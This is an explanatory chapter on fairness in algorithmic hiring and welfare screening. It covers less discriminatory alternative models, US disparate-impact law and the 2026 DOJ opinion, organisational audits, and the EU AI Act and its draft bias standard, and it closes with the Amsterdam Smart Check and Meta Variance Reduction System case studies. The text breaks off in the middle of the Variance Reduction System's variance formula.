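Hindsight makes the search look easier than it is. Someone who already knows who was qualified can take the first model's decisions, reject the 5 unqualified people it chose from A and add the 4 qualified people it missed in B. The revised decisions contain only 18 mistakes and have an impact ratio of 28/40, or 0.70. Such an alternative nearly always exists for past data, but it may be useless for the next applicants. A company can unintentionally make a related error if it tries a thousand models and reports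 the one with the smallest gap on its test data, because that result is partly luck. Black, Gillis and Hall warn about this risk in *D-hacking* (2024). The remedy is to check the chosen model on fresh data.

Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the model with the smallest disparity at a given level of performance is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a weak reason not to search, because the law requires only a better model, not the best one, and they found that simple strategies that need little computation often worked well. Finally, they warn that if the lender's profit is the only test of whether an alternative serves the same purpose, that alternative may narrow the gap between groups but leave borrowers in both worse off.

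Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a search method for linear models, which add up weighted features. The method either finds a model that meets the lender's performance limits with less disparity or certifies that no linear model does. A lender could show this certificate to a regulator, but it would not rule out less discriminatory models of other types or models that use features the lender never collected.

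### Disparate-impact law

Employers search for less discriminatory models partly because they may have to justify not doing so under US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

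A case that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. For the hiring model, the evidence would begin with the selection rates of 45% and 24%. If an employer's process has elements that can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows the applicant to challenge it as a whole, which could help when nobody can say which feature caused the gap.
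2. The employer must show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It might produce a validation study showing that people with higher scores perform better at work.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less disparity. The second model in the table would be a strong candidate.

The four-fifths rule helps with the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an agency generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring model, at 0.53, and the alternative, at 0.64, both fail. To pass with 69 interviews, the employer would have to invite about 38 people from A and 31 from B.

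The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If an employer selects 4 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but one more selection would have made the groups equal. If it selects 50% of one group of 10,000 and 45% of another the same size, the ratio is 0.90, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guidelines therefore allow for statistical significance and small numbers, and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make a practice illegal.

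### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), written at the request of the EEOC's chair, argues that the guidelines punish unequal results regardless of intent and so press employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion test because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit from the other candidates. The city then lost a suit for intentional discrimination.

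The opinion would keep the disparate impact doctrine as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, but it proposes a tighter test at each step.

Applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer in the hiring example would reply that its model has the same error rates in both groups, and that the gap reflects how many people in each are qualified. That reply would be strong if the employer's records of who is qualified are sound, but those records could contain managers' prejudices, which would make the reply misleading.

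Business necessity would become easy to show, because the practice would need only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The opinion also presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. It condemns the validation studies required by the guidelines, counting 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one type of study. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but the presumption is a poor fit for machine learning. A model can pick up any pattern in past records, including one that nobody would defend as a qualification, and an employer needs validation to detect it.

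Finally, the applicant would have to prove that an alternative has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands. An employer in a dispute like Upstart's would therefore nearly always win, since it is at least debatable whether a model that makes 40 fewer correct predictions in 10,000 is equally effective.

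The opinion also states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is "altering racial balance", which could affect voluntary searches for less discriminatory models. An employer that switches to the second hiring model to raise the impact ratio interviews three fewer people from A, and might face legal claims from them. *Ricci* restricts this less than the opinion suggests. The Supreme Court objected to discarding results after candidates had taken the test, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A search before deployment looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. It also differs from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which the 1991 law expressly forbids.

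### The reply from civil rights advocates

Civil rights advocates fear that the opinion will make it harder for Black workers and other marginalised groups to prove discrimination (Hill, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*, 2026). Former agency leaders have also called it a risk to employers (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). An employer that stops checking its results because the federal government has lost interest can still face a private lawsuit.

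The advocates have a good historical argument. The trial court in *Griggs* had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. The company may well have intended to discriminate, but the court instead reasoned that Congress had aimed the act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

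The proposed tests also fit poorly with the statute. The opinion relies heavily on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that favoured employers, and Congress passed the 1991 amendments partly to undo that decision. The amendments direct courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The requirement that an alternative be equally effective has some earlier support in a 1988 opinion that four justices joined. The low bar for business necessity is harder to reconcile with the statute, which uses the word "necessity".

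The constitutional argument is stronger than the statutory one. The Supreme Court warned in 2015 that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and in 2026 it narrowed a results-based test in voting law to cases where the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. It has not decided whether Title VII must be narrowed in the same way.

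### What has changed since June 2026

The DOJ opinion has changed federal enforcement more than the law. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims. Lawyers disagree about whom it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Both note that it is not a court ruling.

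Federal agencies had already been moving in this direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. After the opinion they went further:

- On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, Husch Blackwell reports.
- On July 31 a rule took effect that removed the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* expects little practical effect on private employers.
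- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
- In December it approved a final rule rescinding the selection guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* dates the vote to December 8 and gives the result as 2–1.

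The EEOC's summary of its plan, quoted in the National Law Review, left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. Courts can also keep using the four-fifths calculation as evidence, since comparing selection rates doesn't require a regulation. But employers have lost the main federal statement of what counts as a warning sign and as adequate validation.

The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, because it falls under a different statute. Age is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known US lawsuit over hiring software, in which applicants claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantage older people. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

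Some states had strengthened their rules before the opinion appeared. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they did not intend it. Even if the EEOC never asks, employers that hire in those states therefore still have reason to audit their models and look for less discriminatory alternatives.

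On the same day in December, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission had used these reports since 1966 to look for signs of discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 defines the groups that auditors must compare by referring to the federal reporting rule, so the city may have to write the categories into its own law.

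## Organisational governance of fairness

An audit may show that a company's hiring model selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Whether the company acts on this result depends largely on who is accountable for it and whether that person can withdraw the model.

### The working parts

A voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility for risk into four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines. The code is about large-scale risks, not bias, but the roles fit the hiring model well:

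- Oversight: a committee of the board checks that the company is managing the risk.
- Ownership: the head of recruitment answers for the model's results.
- Support and monitoring: an analyst calculates each group's selection and error rates every quarter.
- Assurance: internal auditors, who report to the board, check the work of the other three.

The head of recruitment is under pressure to fill posts quickly, which is a good reason to have someone else do the measuring and checking. The code requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An analyst can't do the job without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

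The company also needs records that let a newcomer reconstruct its decisions. If the head of recruitment leaves, the successor should be able to find out who set the threshold at 0.6, which fairness criterion the company chose and what the test results were.

A review can stop a release only if someone has the authority to block it, preferably under a rule set before the results are known. An employer might decide that no model goes live with a gap in true positive rates above five percentage points unless a board committee agrees in writing. In *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020) describe how Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had been built from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

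After release, complaints and monitoring results have to reach someone who can change the model. If 12 of the 15 successful appeals in a quarter concern gaps in employment, the model's owner should ask why it penalises these gaps. Morse and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning from new data can become unfair over time. They recommend that a company return to the design stage whenever the data, its goals or its surroundings change.

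Incentives can undermine fairness governance. If engineers' bonuses depend on launching by June, an analyst who asks for another month of testing is asking them to give up their bonuses.

### An internal audit of the hiring model

The best-known procedure for checking a model before release comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google. A dedicated team of employees follows the product through development. Unlike most outside auditors, they can see the training data and earlier versions of the model. Raji and colleagues borrowed much of the method from aviation, medical devices and finance, where auditors rely on a trail of documents. For the hiring model, the five stages would go roughly like this:

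1. Scoping. The recruitment team supplies its plans for the product and the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of who could be harmed and how badly. They involve outside experts and people from marginalised groups, and hardly touch the model yet.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who is involved, draw a plan of the whole system and interview the people building it. An engineer might mention that "good hire" means a manager's rating of at least four out of five, a choice nobody had written down. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each.
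3. Artifact collection. The auditors check that the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, they can have the product team write it or write it themselves.
4. Testing. The auditors try to provoke the failures they listed, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity.
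5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a plan for repairs with the engineers. All the documents go into a design history file, and a summary goes to the company's leaders.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two hypothetical products. A photo booth that detects smiles can go ahead after the engineers retrain it on more varied faces and make the feature opt-in. A tool that screens families for child abuse may have to be delayed or cancelled. The auditors inform the decision but cannot veto a release, so an organisation that wants them to have that power must grant it separately.

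Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklists, which encourage people to answer without much thought. "How did you test the model on applicants with career breaks?" is harder to answer without giving details than "Did you test for bias?"

Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how small a gap between groups must be, but their audit process doesn't set a limit. They note that safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and think fairness could have similar standards, but don't propose any. They also don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit, a choice that could matter more than how it audits them.

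Internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can turn into reputation management. They regard internal auditing as one check among several, and one that can also produce documents for outsiders to examine. The paper explains how to conduct an audit, but both of its example products are imaginary, so it gives no evidence that audited products are fairer.

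### Hazards outside the model

The hiring model's results table covers 100 applicants from each group. It leaves out people who never heard about the vacancy, so the employer can't tell from any error rate that it advertised in the wrong places.

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, a study from August, offer a way to look for such problems. They adapted a method that safety engineers use to find dangerous conditions before an accident happens. People who know the hiring process work with specialists in bias, and together they:

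1. describe the process, including the people, software and information involved at each step
2. examine every step, decision and hand-over for ways in which it could treat people unfairly
3. judge how serious each hazard is, how likely it is and how it could affect later steps
4. change the process to prevent or control the hazard.

The impact scale runs from "none" to "critical". "None" is for differences in treatment that are deliberate and justified, such as extra time on a test for a disabled applicant. Applied to the hiring example, the analysis might produce entries like these:

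| Step | Hazard | Later effect | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Recruiters visit the same few universities | Few people from B apply, so the next model has few examples to learn from | Advertise more widely |
| Screening | The recruiter sees the score before reading the application | The recruiter looks for reasons to agree with it | Record a first opinion before showing the score |
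| Interview | Each manager asks different questions | Inconsistent ratings become training labels | Use the same questions and a second rater |
| Final choice | One manager decides alone | That manager's preferences shape the team and future ratings | Have a panel decide |

Only the screening step involves the model's output directly, but two of the other hazards would damage the data for its successor.

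Broccia and colleagues first discussed an invented AI-assisted recruitment process with two focus groups. They then analysed real recruitment at an international manufacturer of industrial machinery and at a public university, reconstructing each process from interviews and having staff confirm the result. They found hazards in up to 27% of a process's elements. Staff considered the hazards relevant and most of the proposed changes appropriate, but expected local circumstances to hinder some of them. Independent review and collective decisions were among the remedies that other organisations could adopt.

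The 27% depends partly on how finely the analysts divide up a process, so it does not measure how unfair recruitment was. The evaluation also relies on staff opinions and did not test whether applicants fared differently after the changes. A panel whose members share the same prejudice would not help much.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes much of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. It distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one. An employer that buys the hiring model is a deployer, while one that builds the model itself is both a provider and a deployer.

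Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after release, and must state which managers and staff are responsible for what. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

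This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. The Act prescribes the kinds of procedure a provider must have but sets no maximum gap between groups. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. If monitoring showed that a hiring model discriminated unlawfully, the matter could therefore go to the authorities as well as to the company's quarterly review.

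To look for bias against an ethnic group, a company has to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, on the grounds that bias can arise there too. The new Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and the company meets these conditions:

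- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised staff have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
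- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

An employer that bought the hiring model can now use its applicants' ethnicity to check the results. But it is banned from sharing that data with the vendor, which holds the model, so it would probably have to run the tests itself and send the vendor only the totals. The data must also be deleted, so checking whether a correction still works a year later may require collecting it again.

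Article 4a permits these checks but does not oblige deployers to make them, so an employer can choose not to check how its purchased model treats ethnic minorities without breaching that article. Providers of high-risk systems still have their duties under Article 10.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring models and other systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies. Lawmakers let companies use sensitive data before those dates so that they can look for bias while they prepare.

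The amendments also weakened the rule on staff training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support employees' knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring model is exempt, although Colorado's repealed law would have required it to complete an assessment.

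The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments and invited comments on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It has also published a method for EU-funded researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. Avoiding averages is sensible because they would let strong data protection offset discrimination.

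### The draft standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the detail to European technical standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Napolitano reports that the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was cited on October 14, 2026. Companies can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not the error rates of its models.

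The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October. Under the draft, the provider of the hiring model would first have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It would then justify a metric for each risk, set its tolerances and begin testing. It would record these choices in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

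The order matters because a provider that has already seen the results can choose a fairness metric that its model passes. The hiring model's selection rates differ by 21 percentage points, but its true and false positive rates are identical in both groups, so a provider could choose equalised odds after the test because the model satisfies it. Fixing tolerances in advance makes this harder, though a provider could still run informal tests before it writes anything down.

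The draft also requires the provider to prove that the system is acceptable, which makes a large difference when there is little data. Suppose the tolerance for the gap in true positive rates is five points. The hiring model found 40 of 50 qualified people in A and 16 of 20 in B, so the measured gap is zero. The model would pass if it counted as fair until proven otherwise. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap extends about 17 points in either direction, so the provider has not shown that the true gap is below five. To show that, even with a measured gap of zero, it would need about 350 qualified people in each group. At B's base rate of 20%, that means about 1,750 applicants from B.

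A small employer will rarely have that many, and pooling ethnicity data from a vendor's customers would conflict with the ban on sharing. The provider should still bear the burden of proof, because otherwise it would have an incentive to test on as few people as possible.

The draft is weaker on what happens after the model produces its output, because it requires tests of the data and the output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. If the model recommends qualified people from both groups equally often but recruiters overrule it mainly for candidates from group B, the provider's tests would not reveal the problem. The employer is better placed to measure this, but would need a process for doing so.

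Napolitano identifies two further weaknesses. First, only the provider and the authorities can see the bias profile, and applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness goal the provider chose or how large a gap it accepts. Second, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and can declare that a system is not high-risk. By contrast, an outside investigation by the campaign group Global Witness exposed how Facebook delivered job advertisements. In France, women made up 93% of those who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the system discriminatory, though Meta rejected the French decision.

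The drafting of the standards has also drawn criticism. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public has more reason to know how the rules for choosing metrics were written if companies may choose their own and keep their reasons private.

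### Does governance change results?

Very little evidence links governance to fairer results. Researchers have mostly described procedures or asked staff what they think of them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The best experiment tested individual engineers rather than whole organisations.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, of whom 60 were experienced freelancers and the rest were taking an intensive course at a research university. Each engineer built a model that used biographical details from a job application to predict a person's mathematical ability, then applied it to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The data came from an international survey in which everyone had taken the same test, so the researchers knew the true scores even of people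 an employer would have rejected. They also had the models score candidates who were identical except for gender.

Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The flawed data realistically under-represented some people, which the study's pre-registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes as a bias against women.

| Training data | Additional help | Result |
|---|---|---|
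| Flawed | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and the engineers worked longer |
| Flawed | A reminder that bias was possible | More accurate predictions, but mainly for reasons other than less bias |
| Flawed | The reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

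Most of the bias came from the data. A third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers with better data worked harder and responded more strongly to financial incentives. Paying people to produce a better model may therefore achieve little if the company gives them poor data.

The reminder reduced the scatter of the predictions more than their bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and two engineers' models predict 225 and 265. The average, 245, is 15 points too low. If the models predict 240 and 250 after the reminder, the predictions are less scattered and the typical error is smaller, but the average is still 15 points too low. An employer that judged its bias training by accuracy alone could wrongly conclude that the training had reduced bias.

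Engineers who were women, belonged to a minority or scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias did not write less biased code. But two men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved predictions more than averaging two men's. For example, if two models each have a mean squared error of 100, their average has an error of 90 when the correlation between their errors is 0.8, and 70 when it is 0.4. These findings support mixed teams, provided that the company combines their work, but not the common assumption that women or minority engineers will individually build fairer models.

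Cowgill and colleagues caution that their results may be specific to their setting. Most participants were completing a graded homework assignment, and none had to persuade a manager to delay a launch. Still, improving the data reduced bias more than reminding people to be careful did in the experiment. On this evidence, Article 10 of the AI Act should do more to reduce bias than the rule on staff training.

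Interviews help explain why companies often know what to do about fairness but don't do it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They found that fairness work relied on ad hoc processes and individual advocates, and that a formal checklist could support those advocates. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues traced many difficulties to companies' structure and culture, including incentives that did not reward the work.

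Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed ethics workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and had few numbers to show managers who wanted them. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising problems was also personally risky, especially for those from marginalised backgrounds.

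These studies predate most of the current rules, but practitioners still make the same complaints. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who described fairness programmes as fragmented and often disconnected from the work of building systems. They still had to defend fairness against deadlines and budgets, and several wanted binding standards like the EU's. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

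*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that what an organisation counts as fair also depends on who takes part in the discussion. The researchers ran workshops with nine employees from five departments of Kiva, a US nonprofit through which people lend $25 or more to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommendation system influences which borrowers' loans these lenders see. The employees tended to prioritise the concerns of the people they worked with most, whether lenders, borrowers or the local organisations that arrange the loans. The engineers understood the system best but had the least contact with any of these groups.

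The workshops produced indicators for monitoring the system. Some covered how loans were distributed, and others covered whether the process was consistent and whether Kiva represented people fairly. The researchers plan to use the results for a dashboard that staff can consult when they discuss changes. An employer could similarly bring together recruiters, engineers and recently hired staff before choosing a metric, though rejected applicants would still be unrepresented.

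Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues set out to start better discussions and did not set out to measure whether those discussions changed which borrowers received loans. A company that releases many models could test whether internal audits change outcomes by introducing them for a randomly chosen half of its teams and, a year later, comparing the error rates of all the teams' models on the same groups.

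## Two systems in which all three were tried

Few organisations have combined output constraints, procedural safeguards and governance while disclosing enough for outsiders to follow the result. Amsterdam did so with a model that screened welfare applications. Meta did so under a court settlement, with the system that chooses who sees housing advertisements on its platforms.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

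Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first check. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

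It had good reason to be careful. The Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The first safeguards were procedural. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and the score alone could not lead to a rejection.

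The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

For its output constraint, the city concentrated on people whom the model flagged although their applications were in order. It wanted the same "false positive share" in each group, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

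| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications were in order (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 60% of the others, so the criteria were bound to conflict. The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the choice made the bias look milder, because the false positive share was only 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while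 the false positive rate was 70% higher.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. This table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

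| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighed model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The city applied reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, to Western and non-Western nationalities, and the gap between them almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. The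 impossibility theorems rule out equality on every criterion at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighing by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that this would be hard to notice.

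The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, also objected. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but after two more meetings it still wanted the experiment to end. In March 2022 it wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate". The city carried on without its support. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

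The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased it. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold, which the city could easily have raised, was probably too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants.

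The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22% more women than men, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large nearly one time in five. The investigators also judged who had been wrongly flagged, so some of the apparent bias could have been theirs.

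Amsterdam required evidence that the model was not discriminating. If it had instead required proof of discrimination before stopping, it might have continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that Smart Check was not discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

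The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to using its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's objections apply to the caseworkers too.

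Confidence in these results depends partly on trust in the city. Because of data protection law, Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. When it repeated parts of its analysis, the figures did not exactly match its earlier ones. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considers the differences too small to change the findings.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

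On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department brought its first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the three practices the department challenged. Meta had let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics. It had offered a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, partly on the basis of those characteristics. Its delivery algorithms, which also used those characteristics, then determined who in the chosen audience saw a housing ad.

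Meta settled the same day. It agreed to drop the tool and to give housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected characteristics. Both are procedural safeguards, because they restrict the information that goes into a decision. Meta also paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to change the results of its delivery algorithms.

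As Imana and colleagues describe it, the system works like this:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It adds up all the ad views those users had and calculates each group's share.
2. Once enough people have seen the housing ad, Meta calculates each group's share of that ad's views.
3. It measures the difference between the two distributions, called the variance:

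   variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

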